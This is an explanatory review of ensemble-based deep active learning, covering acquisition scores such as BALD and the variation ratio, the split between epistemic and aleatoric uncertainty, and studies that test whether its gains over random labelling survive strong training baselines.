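# Does Ensemble-Based Deep Active Learning Beat Random Sampling in Practice?

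## How active learning works and how an ensemble chooses what to ask

Active learning is a form of machine learning in which the algorithm chooses which unlabelled examples a human labels next. In ordinary supervised learning, people first label all the examples, for instance by writing down what each photograph in a collection shows, and a neural network then learns to reproduce their labels. Collecting the photographs usually costs little, but labelling them can be expensive, especially when only a specialist can do it, as with skin lesions or medical scans. The aim of active learning is to have the specialist label the examples that will improve the model most.

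One popular rule is to train several neural networks, together called an ensemble, on the same labels and send the human the examples on which the networks disagree. Researchers have measured many times whether this beats picking examples at random, and Lüth, Bungert and colleagues (2023), in *Navigating the Pitfalls of Active Learning Evaluation*, describe the results as "inconsistent and contradictory".

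The answer also matters for AI safety, because some proposals have an AI system consult a human whenever plausible models disagree. Active learning researchers have used disagreement to choose questions since 1992, which makes their work the longest practical trial of that signal.

### The loop

Most deep active learning (active learning with deep neural networks) is pool-based, meaning that the algorithm may pick any example from one large pool of unlabelled data. *A Survey on Deep Active Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure as a short loop. *Deep Bayesian Active Learning with Image Data* (Gal, Islam and Ghahramani, 2017) reports an experiment on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and provides example numbers for each step.

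1. Label a starting set. Gal and colleagues began with 20 images, drawn at random but balanced across the ten digits.
2. Train the model on the labels in hand.
3. Score the pool. An acquisition function gives each unlabelled example a number that stands for how useful its label should be.
4. Label a batch. The human, whom the literature calls the oracle, labels the top-scoring examples. Here the batch was 10 images.
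5. Move the batch into the training set, retrain, and go back to step 3. Gal and colleagues went round 100 times.

The loop stops when the budget runs out or the model is good enough. In nearly all published experiments, the data set is already labeled and the program hides each label until the algorithm picks that image, so no human labels images during the experiment.

Several settings in this loop matter. The size of the starting set matters because the first scores come from a model trained on very little data. Batch size matters too, since small batches let each choice use more recent information, but every batch requires a round of training. Gal and colleagues also reset the network before every round so that a gain from longer training could not be confused with a gain from better data. In a second experiment, on skin cancer images, this pushed a single run to 20 hours. The number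 of labels used for tuning also matters. The MNIST experiment used another 100 labelled images to set the strength of regularisation, five times as many as were in the starting set.

### The random baseline, and two ways to report a gain

The random baseline uses the same loop, model and training procedure, but chooses examples at random. Formally, it is an acquisition function that gives every example a random score between 0 and 1.

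Five networks that average their predictions will usually beat one network, whatever images they are trained on. A fair test of ensemble selection therefore compares an ensemble trained on the selected images with an ensemble trained on random images. Using a single network as the baseline would attribute the gain from averaging to the selection of images.

Papers compare active learning with random selection either by the accuracy each reaches with the same number of labels or by the number of labels each needs to reach the same accuracy. In the MNIST experiment, random selection needed 835 labeled images to bring the error down to 5%, while the best acquisition function needed 295, about 65% fewer. In a run with a larger validation set and 1,000 labels for each method, random selection had an error of 4.66% and the best function 1.64%, a difference of about three percentage points.

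The same method can save many labels yet improve accuracy only modestly, because learning curves flatten as labels accumulate, and on the flat part even a small gain in accuracy takes many randomly chosen labels. The saving also depends on the target accuracy. To reach 10% error, the method needed 120 labeled images and random sampling needed 255, a saving of 53%. A claim like "half the labels" is therefore hard to interpret without the target accuracy and the absolute number of labels.

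A practitioner with a new pool of unlabeled data cannot compare active learning with random sampling without buying labels for both runs, which defeats the purpose of saving on labels. Lüth and colleagues call this the validation paradox. The practitioner has to trust evidence from other data sets, starting sets and batch sizes, so the variety of that evidence matters a great deal.

### Query by committee

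The idea of asking where models disagree goes back to *Query by Committee* (Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky, 1992). In the paper, a "teacher" is a hidden rule that sorts inputs into positive and negative, and "students" are models that learn the rule from the teacher's answers. Many settings of a student's weights will fit the answers so far. The algorithm draws a committee of an even number of students at random from those settings, finds an input that splits the committee evenly between positive and negative, and asks the teacher to classify it. If the committee is large, about half of those settings lie on each side of the split, so either answer eliminates about half of them and provides about one bit of information, the most a yes-or-no answer can carry.

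In a simple guessing game, a teacher picks a number between 0 and 1 and answers each of the student's guesses with "higher" or "lower". A random guess teaches the student something only if it falls between the largest guess that was too low and the smallest that was too high. As this gap closes, fewer random guesses land in it, so the error shrinks only as an inverse power of the number of guesses. Committee members can disagree only about points inside the gap, so choosing guesses where they disagree keeps every guess in the gap, and the error falls exponentially.

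Seung and colleagues found the same contrast for the perceptron, a very simple neural network, though a committee of two did hardly better than random questions when there were still few examples. They also noted that their algorithm screened random inputs until it found one the committee disagreed on, and that this search took longer as the committee members improved.

These are toy models in which the student can represent the teacher's rule exactly and the teacher never makes a mistake. In *Information, Prediction, and Query by Committee*, Freund, Seung and colleagues (1992) showed more generally that the error falls exponentially whenever each question gives a committee of two at least some fixed amount of information. This strong guarantee explains much of the idea's appeal. But neither result covers a deep network that learns from human labels, some of which are wrong.

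### Where the committee comes from

Far too many weight settings of a deep network fit a data set for anyone to sample evenly from all of them. Most papers use one of two substitutes that need less computation.

Deep ensembles are the more direct method. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, train several networks of the same design, each with different random starting weights and a different random ordering of the data, and average their predicted probabilities. Every network sees all the data. Giving each network its own random resample, the classical alternative, made results worse because a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. They recommended five networks, which is still the usual number.

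Networks with the same design and the same data disagree because training from different starting weights leads to different solutions. These solutions all fit the labelled examples, but little forces them to match on inputs unlike those examples. In *The power of ensembles for active learning in image classification*, Beluch, Genewein and colleagues removed each source of randomness in turn. Active learning became clearly worse when every member had the same starting weights, while using the same data order for every member made a negligible difference.

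The drawback is that five networks take five times the computation of one in every round of the loop. Monte Carlo dropout imitates an ensemble with less computation by training only one network. Dropout is a common training technique that switches off a random share of a network's units at each step. Normally all the units are back on when the network makes predictions, but Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, kept dropout on. They passed the same input through one trained network many times, with different units off each time, and used the spread of the outputs as a measure of uncertainty. They also showed that this approximates Bayesian inference, which keeps a probability distribution over the weights instead of a single setting.

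Each pass then serves as a committee member, but all the members share one set of trained weights, so they stay close to one solution. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) concludes that dropout tends to understate a model's uncertainty for this reason, particularly on inputs unlike the training data. It calls deep ensembles the de facto gold standard, but adds that their advantage narrows once the individual networks' confidence is well calibrated.

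### Four ways to score an example

Once it has a committee, the algorithm must score each example in the pool. For a committee of T members, pₜ(c) is the probability that member t gives to class c, and p̄(c) is the average of these probabilities over the members. Entropy, H(p) = −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c), measures in bits how spread out a set of probabilities is. It is 0 bits for certainty and 1 bit for an even choice between two classes.

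Predictive entropy is the entropy of the averaged prediction. It is the oldest of the four scores and the only one that also works with a single network.

BALD stands for Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement and comes from Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*. They started from the goal that a label should tell as much as possible about the model's weights θ. The natural score is the expected drop in uncertainty about the weights, H(θ) minus the average of H(θ) after each possible answer. Computing that directly is hopeless for a large model. It needs the entropy of a distribution over a huge number of weights, and an update of the model for every candidate example and every possible label. But this quantity is a mutual information, and mutual information is symmetric: what the label tells about the weights equals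 what the weights tell about the label. The score therefore becomes the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the members' own predictions. Both terms involve only class probabilities, which the ensemble has already produced. (The derivation assumes one question at a time, a condition that large batches break.)

The variation ratio is the share of members that do not vote for the most popular class. Predictive variance is the average squared distance between each member's probability and the mean.

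Suppose an ensemble of four networks classifies two items from the pool in a two-class task. For item A, all four networks give class 1 a probability of 0.51. For item B, two networks give class 1 a probability of 0.95 and the other two give it 0.05.

| Score | Formula | Item A | Item B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive entropy | H(p̄) | 1.00 bits | 1.00 bits |
| BALD | H(p̄) − mean of H(pₜ) | 0 | 0.71 bits |
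| Variation ratio | 1 − (votes for the top class) / T | 0 | 0.5 |
| Predictive variance | mean of (pₜ(c) − p̄(c))² over members and classes | 0 | 0.20 |

The averaged prediction is 0.51 for item A and 0.50 for item B, so both have an entropy of about 1 bit. BALD distinguishes them by subtracting the average entropy of the individual networks' predictions. On A, each network's own entropy is also about 1 bit, so the BALD score is about 0. On B, each network makes a fairly confident prediction, with an entropy of 0.29 bits, so the score is 0.71 bits. If a single network outputs 0.5, the item could be like either A or B, which is the main argument for using an ensemble despite the extra computation.

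Counting votes is cruder than it looks in the table. If item B's probabilities were 0.51, 0.51, 0.49 and 0.49, its variation ratio would still be 0.5, but its BALD score would drop to 0.0003 bits. Houlsby and colleagues criticized the original committee rule for ignoring the members' confidence in this way. Gal and colleagues compute the variation ratio from averaged probabilities instead of votes, which gives item A a score of 0.49, almost the same as item B. Beluch and colleagues count votes, as in the table.

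### Two kinds of uncertainty

Items A and B illustrate the difference between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, which is central to the debate. More data can reduce epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge, but not aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise in the outcome itself. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) compares a coin flip with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person who speaks no Swahili might give even odds in both cases, but could remove only the uncertainty about the word, by checking a dictionary.

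Item A resembles the coin: every network predicts that the label could go either way, and one more label will probably not change that. Item B resembles the Swahili word. The networks make confident but incompatible predictions, so at least two of them are badly wrong, and a label would show which. The BALD formula is a rearrangement of this split, in which total uncertainty, H(p̄), equals an aleatoric part, the mean of H(pₜ), plus an epistemic part, which is BALD. Active learning should choose items whose labels would reduce the epistemic part.

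The formula separates aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty only imperfectly. Four networks can all predict 0.51 because the label is noisy or because they share the same gap in their training data, and the formula counts both cases as aleatoric. The split also depends on which features describe the data. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give the example of two overlapping classes that separate completely once the model receives one more feature, which removes uncertainty that had looked irreducible. Gillis and Trappenberg therefore treat the decomposition as a modelling convention, not a fact about the data.

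BALD also does not peak under complete ignorance. If the members' probabilities were spread evenly from 0 to 1, which is a natural way to represent knowing nothing, BALD would be only about 0.28 bits, well below its value for item B. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) cites this as one reason to split the variance instead. For item B, that method splits a total variance of 0.25 into 0.05 aleatoric and 0.20 epistemic, so the two methods give similar results here.

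How much the choice of score matters depends on how noisy the labels are. In the MNIST experiment, the variation ratio reached 5% error with 295 images, BALD with 335 and plain entropy with 355, averaged over only three runs. A score based on the members' standard deviation, which is closely related to predictive variance, needed 695 and was not much better than random selection. Entropy did nearly as well as BALD even though it cannot separate A from B, probably because few handwritten digits are truly ambiguous. Houlsby and colleagues point out that the two scores are equivalent when the labels have no noise. Entropy and the committee vote both did poorly on an artificial data set with a block of noisy points along the boundary between the classes.

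## The case that ensembles beat random selection

Before 2017, most attempts at active learning on images used kernel methods, an older family of models that rely on similarity between images. Gal and colleagues saw two obstacles to using deep networks instead. These networks usually need a lot of data, while active learning starts with very little, and they rarely represent their own uncertainty, which many acquisition functions require. Monte Carlo dropout seemed likely to remove both obstacles, and the reduction in labels needed on MNIST was early evidence that it did.

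To check that the uncertainty estimates were responsible, Gal and colleagues ran the same acquisition functions with dropout switched off at prediction time, so that one ordinary network scored the pool. The version with dropout learned faster and reached higher accuracy. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because BALD cannot rank the pool at all with only one network. The dropout version also averages many passes for its test predictions, which can raise accuracy whatever images it trained on.

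Their second experiment used 900 images of skin lesions, 173 of them malignant. They started from a network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, then trained it on 100 labelled lesions and added 100 more per round. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the model scores a random malignant image above a random benign one (0.5 is guessing). BALD reached a higher AUC with fewer labels than random selection. After four rounds it even beat a model trained on the entire pool, perhaps because it had avoided images with unreliable labels. But each test set held only 200 images, and the AUC varied widely between the two random splits of the data. The variation ratio, which had worked best on MNIST, gave every lesion in the pool the same value, so it could not rank them.

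Similar results followed for text. Siddhant and Lipton (2018), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Natural Language Processing*, compared acquisition functions across several language tasks, data sets and models. BALD significantly beat random selection in every setting, whether it estimated uncertainty with dropout or with a network that learns a probability distribution for each weight.

### Five real networks

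All of this evidence comes from single networks used to approximate an ensemble. Beluch and colleagues instead trained ensembles of five networks, scored the pool mainly by variation ratio, and retrained from scratch after every batch. They compared the ensemble with Monte Carlo dropout (25 passes) and with a single network that used entropy, and they repeated the main experiments five times.

Their clearest result is on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They trained DenseNet, a deep image network, on 500 labelled images at first and added 2,000 per round. The table gives the average number of labels each method needed to reach a given accuracy, with the figure for the same model under random selection in brackets.

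| Method | 80% accuracy | 85% accuracy | 87.5% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble, variation ratio | 4,718 (6,032) | 7,053 (9,613) | 9,187 (12,830) |
| Monte Carlo dropout, variation ratio | 6,255 (7,470) | 9,888 (13,248) | 13,388 (not reached) |
| Single network, entropy | 6,711 (7,661) | 9,959 (13,300) | 12,453 (not reached) |

The ensemble needed 2,560 fewer labels (27%) to reach 85% accuracy with active selection than with random selection. The standard deviation between runs was about 200 labels with active selection and 450 with random selection, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

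Because each method has its own random baseline, the table also separates the benefit of choosing images from the benefit of averaging networks. With randomly chosen images, going from one network to five cut the number of labels needed from 13,300 to 9,613, a larger saving than selection produced. The single network, selecting images using only its own entropy, saved 25% against its own baseline, nearly the same proportion as the ensemble saved.

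The ensemble does better on the other measure of gain. Over most of the CIFAR-10 run, selection raised its accuracy by 3.19 percentage points, against 2.30 for the single network and 2.23 for dropout. On MNIST, dropout gained as much as the ensemble (3.98 and 3.96 points). These experiments give good evidence that selection beats random sampling, but weaker evidence that the selection has to come from an ensemble. When Beluch and colleagues replaced DenseNet with a small network of four convolutional layers, the uncertainty-based methods differed little on CIFAR-10.

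The gain on ImageNet was smaller and took longer to appear. The ensemble and the random baseline were level at 80,000 images, and a gap opened only from about 160,000. At 280,000 images, the ensemble's accuracy was 0.494 and the baseline's was 0.470, though this last point comes from a single run. By interpolation between the published points, the ensemble needed roughly 253,000 labels to match the final accuracy of random selection, about 10% fewer. Training five networks on ImageNet takes a lot of computation, so Beluch and colleagues added 40,000 images at a time. They thought smaller batches would probably have brought a faster improvement.

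They also tested the method on diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. About 19% of the images showed disease serious enough for referral. After 21,000 labels, the ensemble had an AUC of 0.983 with images it selected and 0.965 with random ones, so it misordered 1.7% of pairs of one diseased and one healthy image instead of 3.5%. By then the ensemble had found 74.7% of all diseased images, against 30.6% for random selection, so the rarity of the disease may explain much of the gain.

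### Why the ensemble chose better than dropout

Beluch and colleagues then changed one feature of the ensemble at a time, using the small network on CIFAR-10. The ensemble members' different starting weights accounted for only part of the gap between the ensemble and dropout.

Network capacity also mattered. Each dropout pass turns off many units, so it uses a smaller network than an ensemble member does. When the ensemble members had 25% fewer units in their convolutional layers and 50% fewer in their dense layers, the ensemble's accuracy fell roughly to the level of dropout. But enlarging the dropout network brought almost no benefit, so size alone cannot explain the gap either. Varying the ensemble from three to seven members made little difference, and an ensemble of three still beat dropout that used many more passes.

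These changes affect both which images the ensemble picks and how well it learns from them. To separate the two effects, Beluch and colleagues trained the dropout network on images the ensemble had selected, and an ensemble on images dropout had selected. In both cases, the ensemble did only marginally better than the dropout network trained on the same images, so accuracy depended much more on the images than on the model. This is the best evidence in the paper that the selection itself mattered, although it fits awkwardly with the DenseNet results, where averaging five networks saved thousands of labels. The swap used the small network, and the result may not hold for the larger one.

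*Deep Ensemble Bayesian Active Learning* (Pop and Fulop, 2018) offers an explanation for dropout's weaker choices. On MNIST, a dropout network picked far more of some digits than others, especially in the first 100 images. To check whether the favoured digits were simply harder, Pop and Fulop trained a network on all 60,000 training images and measured its uncertainty on each digit. The favoured digits did not stand out. They concluded that all the dropout passes had collapsed around one solution, or a few similar ones, and were overconfident elsewhere. To address this, they combined three dropout networks with different starting weights. In experiments repeated three times, this ensemble outperformed both a single dropout network and an ordinary ensemble of three networks.

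Ensembles also gave more reliable probabilities when labels were scarce. With the first 500 CIFAR-10 labels, Beluch and colleagues measured a Brier score (an error measure for predicted probabilities; lower is better) of 0.09 for the ensemble, 0.27 for dropout and 0.38 for the single network. After three more rounds, dropout's score nearly matched the ensemble's.

The theory predicts that selecting on epistemic uncertainty alone should work better than selecting on total uncertainty, but Beluch and colleagues found no improvement. They tested this with Monte Carlo dropout, so the result may reflect a poor estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

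### Deep Probabilistic Ensembles

A second group soon tested the idea with a different kind of ensemble, and its results bear on the same puzzle. Chitta, Lesnikowski and Alvarez (2018), in *Large-Scale Visual Active Learning with Deep Probabilistic Ensembles*, trained eight networks together with a penalty on how each weight varies across them. If a weight has mean μ and standard deviation σ across the eight networks, the penalty for it is

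log σ² + s²/σ² + μ²/σ²,

where s² is a variance fixed in advance. The first term discourages the networks from drifting very far apart. The second becomes huge when they nearly coincide, so it forces them to stay different, and the third holds the average weight near zero. The aim was to make an ensemble behave more like a proper Bayesian model while keeping it easy to train.

One CIFAR-10 experiment started with 2,000 randomly chosen labeled images and doubled the total each round. At 16,000 labels, the ensemble reached 94.33% accuracy with images chosen by active learning and 91.08% with random ones. With 8,000 actively chosen labels, it reached 90.15%, less than one percentage point below the random result with twice as many labels.

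Chitta and colleagues also ran a single network and an ordinary ensemble, each with its own random baseline. Subtracting each baseline gives the gain from active selection, in percentage points, at the largest budget tested.

| Data set | Single network | Ordinary ensemble | Deep Probabilistic Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | +3.16 | +3.01 | +3.25 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | +1.31 | +3.25 | +3.47 |
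| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | −0.41 | +3.10 | +3.22 |

On CIFAR-10, the single network gained as much from selection as the ensembles did, much as in the DenseNet experiment. On the data sets with more classes, it gained less than they did, and on ImageNet its choices were slightly worse than random, while both kinds of ensemble gained about three points. This result is probably the strongest support from 2018 for using an ensemble rather than just any uncertainty score. The ImageNet budgets were small, at most 4% of the training images. The special penalty added little to an ordinary ensemble.

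The choice of acquisition function hardly mattered on CIFAR-10. With 16,000 labels, the five functions tested gave accuracies between 93.92% and 94.33%. Predictive entropy was best, and BALD reached 93.97%. Even the sum of the members' own entropies, which captures only aleatoric uncertainty and ignores disagreement, reached 94.10%, though it fell below random selection on CIFAR-100 with 4,000 labels (38.47% against 39.57%). The ensemble's gain on CIFAR-10 therefore cannot depend much on disagreement, which agrees with the failed test of epistemic uncertainty by Beluch and colleagues.

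Chitta and colleagues also applied the method to driving scenes, where the network must assign a class to every pixel. They measured the overlap between predicted and true regions as a percentage of their combined area. Selection raised the average overlap from 48.4% to 50.1%. For motorcycles, which had only 240 examples in the training set, the overlap rose from 16.9% to 36.8%. Selection made almost no difference for several common classes, such as vegetation and buildings.

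### Cheaper ensembles

Like dropout, the method in *Snapshot Ensembles* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2017) avoids training five or eight networks in every round. It gets several networks from one training run. The learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step, falls until the network settles into a solution. The program saves a copy of the weights, then raises the learning rate to push the network out of that solution and lets it settle into another. The saved copies form the ensemble.

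Beluch and colleagues tried snapshot ensembles for active learning and found that they did not beat an ordinary ensemble. But in 2023, *A Simple Yet Powerful Deep Active Learning With Snapshots Ensembles* reported that snapshots from a single training run selected better images than either dropout or deep ensembles. Its algorithm also continues one training run through all the rounds instead of restarting each time.

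Rakesh (2021), in *Efficacy of Bayesian Neural Networks in Active Learning*, found that an ensemble did worse than Monte Carlo dropout when each round continued from the previous round's weights, and attributed this to overfitting and to the networks forgetting what they had learned earlier. When the networks were retrained from scratch each round, the ensemble needed about five members to match a Bayesian neural network that has only twice the parameters of a single network.

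### Gains in the sciences, and since 2023

Some of the largest reported savings come from chemistry and physics, where labels come from slow simulations. Smith, Nebgen and colleagues (2018), in *Less is more*, trained five networks to predict the energies of molecules and ran a quantum-mechanical calculation wherever the five disagreed by more than a threshold. Disagreement tracked error well on a test set of small molecules, where the typical energy error was 7.4 kcal/mol when disagreement was above the threshold and 1.5 when it was below. Their model matched an earlier one, ANI-1, with 10% as much data.

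That figure needs careful interpretation because it comes from a comparison with an older data set, built by systematically sampling small molecules, rather than with a random sample from the same pool. The procedure also began by pruning the ANI-1 data, checking predictions against known energies to choose which structures to keep. A project without that earlier data would have had to obtain more labels.

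In *Active learning for photonic crystals*, Lopez, Loh and colleagues (2026) used a better random baseline, with the same architecture, training schedule and augmentation as the ensemble, including all the rotations and reflections that leave the physics unchanged. Photonic crystals are materials whose repeating structure can block certain frequencies of light, and the task was to predict the width of the blocked band. An ensemble of ten networks needed only about a third as many labels to match the final accuracy that random selection reached with 2,500. Results were consistent across ten runs with different starting sets.

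So a careful training recipe does not always remove the gain. But the labels came from a simulator and so contained no human error, which is about the most favourable case for uncertainty sampling. A single network with a Bayesian last layer also did as well as the ensemble of ten, needing 935 labels on average.

Simulated labels do not guarantee success either. *Pretrained Model Representations as Acquisition Signals for Active Learning of MLIPs* (2026) tested committees on interatomic potentials, models that predict the energies of atomic structures and the forces within them. Selecting structures whose energies the networks disagreed about could improve the final energy predictions, but the force predictions improved more slowly than with random selection. Disagreement correlated only weakly with error, unlike in Smith and colleagues' study.

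*Training Ensembles With Inliers and Outliers for Semi Supervised Active Learning* (Stojnic, 2024) reports better results than all existing methods on image pools that contain irrelevant images. The ensemble helps choose which images to label and supplies provisional labels for images that no human has labelled. The paper credits the result to several components working together, so the result is weaker evidence for selecting images by ensemble disagreement than the total gain suggests.

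### What the training recipes left out

The image experiments of 2017 and 2018 generally used the same training recipe for random and active selection. This makes the comparison fair, but a gain measured with a weak recipe might shrink with a better one. With data augmentation, for example, the network trains on altered copies of each labelled image (flipped, cropped or recoloured), so it learns more from each label. Beluch and colleagues trained their ImageNet networks without augmentation. Chitta and colleagues used random crops and flips for classification but no augmentation for the driving scenes.

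The choice of network and training procedure can matter more than how the labelled examples are selected. In the DenseNet experiment, a single network needed 13,300 random labels to reach 85% on CIFAR-10. The single network of Chitta and colleagues, a different design trained with crops and flips, reached 86.4% with 8,000 random labels. The two papers also differ in other ways, including how they decided when to stop training, so the difference cannot be attributed to augmentation alone. But it is larger than any reduction in labels that active selection achieved in either paper at that accuracy. Similarly, *BatchBALD* (2019) significantly improved on the MNIST results of Gal and colleagues with a different architecture, settings and retraining procedure.

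Defenders of ensemble selection can reply that some gains came with reasonable training recipes. Selection still added three points on CIFAR-10 when training used crops and flips, and the retinopathy networks used both augmentation and pretrained weights. However, Munjal (2022) found that strong regularisation narrowed the gap between active and random selection.

These early experiments also did not train on the unlabelled pool, as semi-supervised learning does, even though active learning assumes that such a pool exists. Gal and colleagues included semi-supervised models in their comparison on MNIST. The best of these, a larger network called the ladder network, had an error of 0.84% with 1,000 randomly chosen labels and the remaining 59,000 images unlabelled. This was about half the error of their best acquisition function with the same number of labels.

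## The case that the gains vanish against a well-trained baseline

Better training and active learning both aim to get more out of a few labels, so a good training recipe may already provide most of the benefit of well-chosen images. Since 2019, several groups have tested this by rerunning published selection methods under a shared and often stronger recipe.

### Augmentation and unlabelled images

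*Parting with Illusions about Deep Active Learning* (Mittal, Tatarchenko and colleagues, 2019) compared four selection rules with random selection on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The rules were entropy, the variation ratio of a five-network ensemble, core-set and Learning Loss. Core-set picks images so that every unlabelled image lies close to a labelled one, and Learning Loss adds a small module that predicts the size of the network's error on each image. The ensemble only chose images. A single network was then trained on them and tested, so averaging the five networks' predictions could not inflate the result. Each run began with 5,000 labels and added 2,500 per round, up to 20,000.

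Without augmentation, all four active methods clearly beat random selection on CIFAR-10, and Learning Loss had the largest gain, 3.2 percentage points. Mittal and colleagues then added crops, flips, masked-out patches and a set of automatically discovered image transformations. Accuracy rose sharply for every method, and the active methods ended up within 0.4 points of each other, though this spread doesn't measure their lead over random selection. The paper still concludes that active learning works with augmentation on CIFAR-10. The results were weaker on CIFAR-100, where Learning Loss led by only 1.4 points without augmentation and some active methods fell below random selection with augmentation.

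Training on the unlabelled pool made a bigger difference. The semi-supervised method trains a network to give the same prediction on an unlabelled image and on an altered copy of it. With labels for 5,000 randomly chosen images, this network was almost as accurate as the actively trained networks were with 20,000. Combining active selection with semi-supervised training did not help reliably. Learning Loss added 0.7 points on CIFAR-10 after six rounds, but it had trouble matching random selection on CIFAR-100.

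Mittal and colleagues also tried much smaller budgets, starting with 250 labels on CIFAR-10 and 500 on CIFAR-100 and adding the same number each round. Random selection with semi-supervised training did best on both data sets, and some active methods did considerably worse than random. Without semi-supervised training, only the ensemble beat random selection, and only marginally. This is weak evidence, because they ran the ensemble twice and the other methods three times. They suspected that active selection skews the labelled set away from the true mix of images, but did not test this.

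Labelling a photograph takes one click, so the comparison was repeated on a task that takes more work: outlining every object in an image, at about 33 clicks each. Selecting images by entropy beat random selection by about 1.1 points of overlap. When training also used the unlabelled images, random selection improved by 4.1 points and no active method beat it.

### Twenty-five runs for each method

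*Towards Robust and Reproducible Active Learning Using Neural Networks* (Munjal, Hayat and colleagues, 2020) starts from a discrepancy between two earlier papers, which reported random baselines on CIFAR-10 that were 13 points apart with the same share of labels and nominally identical settings. Random selection has no design choices, so most of that gap must come from how the two groups trained their networks. The gap is about four times the gain that Beluch and colleagues measured for ensemble selection on the same data set.

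Munjal and colleagues reran seven selection methods with VGG16, an older and fairly simple image network. One was query by committee, which used five networks and the variation ratio. As in the 2019 comparison, the committee chose the images and a separate single network learned from them. They drew five random starting sets and trained five networks on each, for 25 runs per method. The table shows the average accuracy over those runs, in per cent, for the committee method and for random selection.

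| Data set and method | 20% labelled | 30% labelled | 40% labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, random | 76.8 | 80.4 | 82.2 |
| CIFAR-10, committee | 76.6 | 80.2 | 82.3 |
| CIFAR-100, random | 35.7 | 43.2 | 49.0 |
| CIFAR-100, committee | 34.7 | 42.6 | 48.3 |

The committee did worse than random selection in five of the six comparisons. A statistical test found no significant difference between random selection and any of the seven methods. Accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation of 1 to 2.5 points, so even 25 runs could fail to detect a true gain of half a point, though they would probably detect a gain of three points.

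They then added two regularisation techniques. One applies random transformations to the training images, and the other averages several copies of the weights saved during training. With 10% of the images labelled at random, accuracy rose from 69.5% to 79.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 26.6% to 36.7% on CIFAR-100. In the main runs, no selection rule beat random selection by more than 2.6 points, and that lead was for a single starting set. On CIFAR-10, random selection with regularisation reached 86.2% using 20% of the labels, which was higher than its accuracy without regularisation using 40%.

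The choice of optimiser, the algorithm that updates the weights, could also create or remove a gain. In one test, Munjal and colleagues trained a different network, ResNet-18, on the images that VGG16 had helped select. With one common optimiser and 30% of the labels, VAAL, which looks for images unlike the labelled ones, beat random selection by 79.6% to 77.3%. With another common optimiser, random selection reached 84.1% and VAAL 83.8%. When they added regularisation to the first optimiser, random selection reached 89.0% and the committee 88.9%.

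Their ImageNet experiment shows how easily a single run can mislead. They lacked the resources to train a committee, so they compared only core-set and VAAL with random selection. In the first run with regularisation, both methods beat random selection in every round, and VAAL led it by 1.3 points at 15% of the labels. When they repeated the run, random selection led VAAL by 0.7 points at 15%.

### Why a weak baseline inflates the gain

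Without augmentation, a network needs new labelled images to learn to ignore shifts, flips and distortions, so it probably benefits more from images unlike the ones it already has. With augmentation, it needs fewer of those images. The learning curves of Munjal and colleagues fit this explanation. On CIFAR-10, going from 10% to 20% of the labels added 7.8 points without regularisation and 6.3 with it. Going from 30% to 40% added 2.3 points without it and 1.4 with it. Extra labels helped the regularised network less, so better-chosen labels probably did too.

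Comparisons across papers can inflate the gain much more. The random baseline in the original VAAL paper reached 76.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels, while the regularised random baseline of Munjal and colleagues reached 79.9% with only 10%. A new method could therefore easily beat the VAAL paper's baseline and still be worse than random selection with good training.

Poorly regularised networks also vary more from run to run, which adds noise to the comparison. If seven methods that are no better than random sampling each get one run, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best will on average appear about two points better than it is. *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026), a review of methods for tracking wildlife, therefore treats repeated random baselines as the minimum standard for showing that a gain comes from selection.

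However, even a small gain in accuracy can save many labels where the learning curve is flat. On the last stretch of the regularised CIFAR-10 curve, labelling 5,000 more randomly chosen images raised accuracy by only 1.4 points, so a selection rule that added half a point would save roughly 1,800 labels. The sceptical papers mostly report accuracy rather than labels saved, which can make selection look less useful than it would be to someone paying for labels.

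### How often selection loses on images and text

Gashi, Deng and Elezi (2024), in *Deep Active Learning*, trained over 3,000 networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, and two collections of larger object photographs, Caltech-101 and Caltech-256. They ran each method five times under the same settings. The experiments included 51 rounds across the four image collections, not counting the starting sets. The table shows the number of rounds in which each method's average accuracy was higher than random selection's, and its final lead in percentage points.

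| Rule | Rounds ahead, of 51 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Caltech-101 | Caltech-256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 42 | +2.5 | +3.2 | +7.3 | +2.2 |
| Core-set | 41 | +2.0 | +1.4 | +3.8 | +1.3 |
| Learning Loss | 31 | +1.8 | +1.5 | +2.2 | −0.7 |
| BALD | 25 | +2.0 | −0.1 | +0.7 | +1.6 |
| Variation ratio | 19 | −0.1 | −0.2 | +0.8 | +1.2 |

These results only partly support the sceptics. Newer and more complicated rules did no better than entropy, the simplest one, and two rules beat random selection in fewer than half the rounds. But entropy usually beat random selection, and the nine rounds it lost were all at 8,000 labels or fewer. To match the accuracy that random selection reached with 20,000 labels, entropy needed about 11,300 on CIFAR-10 and 16,800 on CIFAR-100, or 43% and 16% fewer.

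The random baseline was not weak either. With 20,000 labels it reached 91.9% on CIFAR-10, compared with 89.7% for Munjal and colleagues' regularised VGG16 with about the same number. Selection still added 2.5 points. This is probably the best evidence against the strong form of the sceptical claim, that any well-trained baseline removes the gain.

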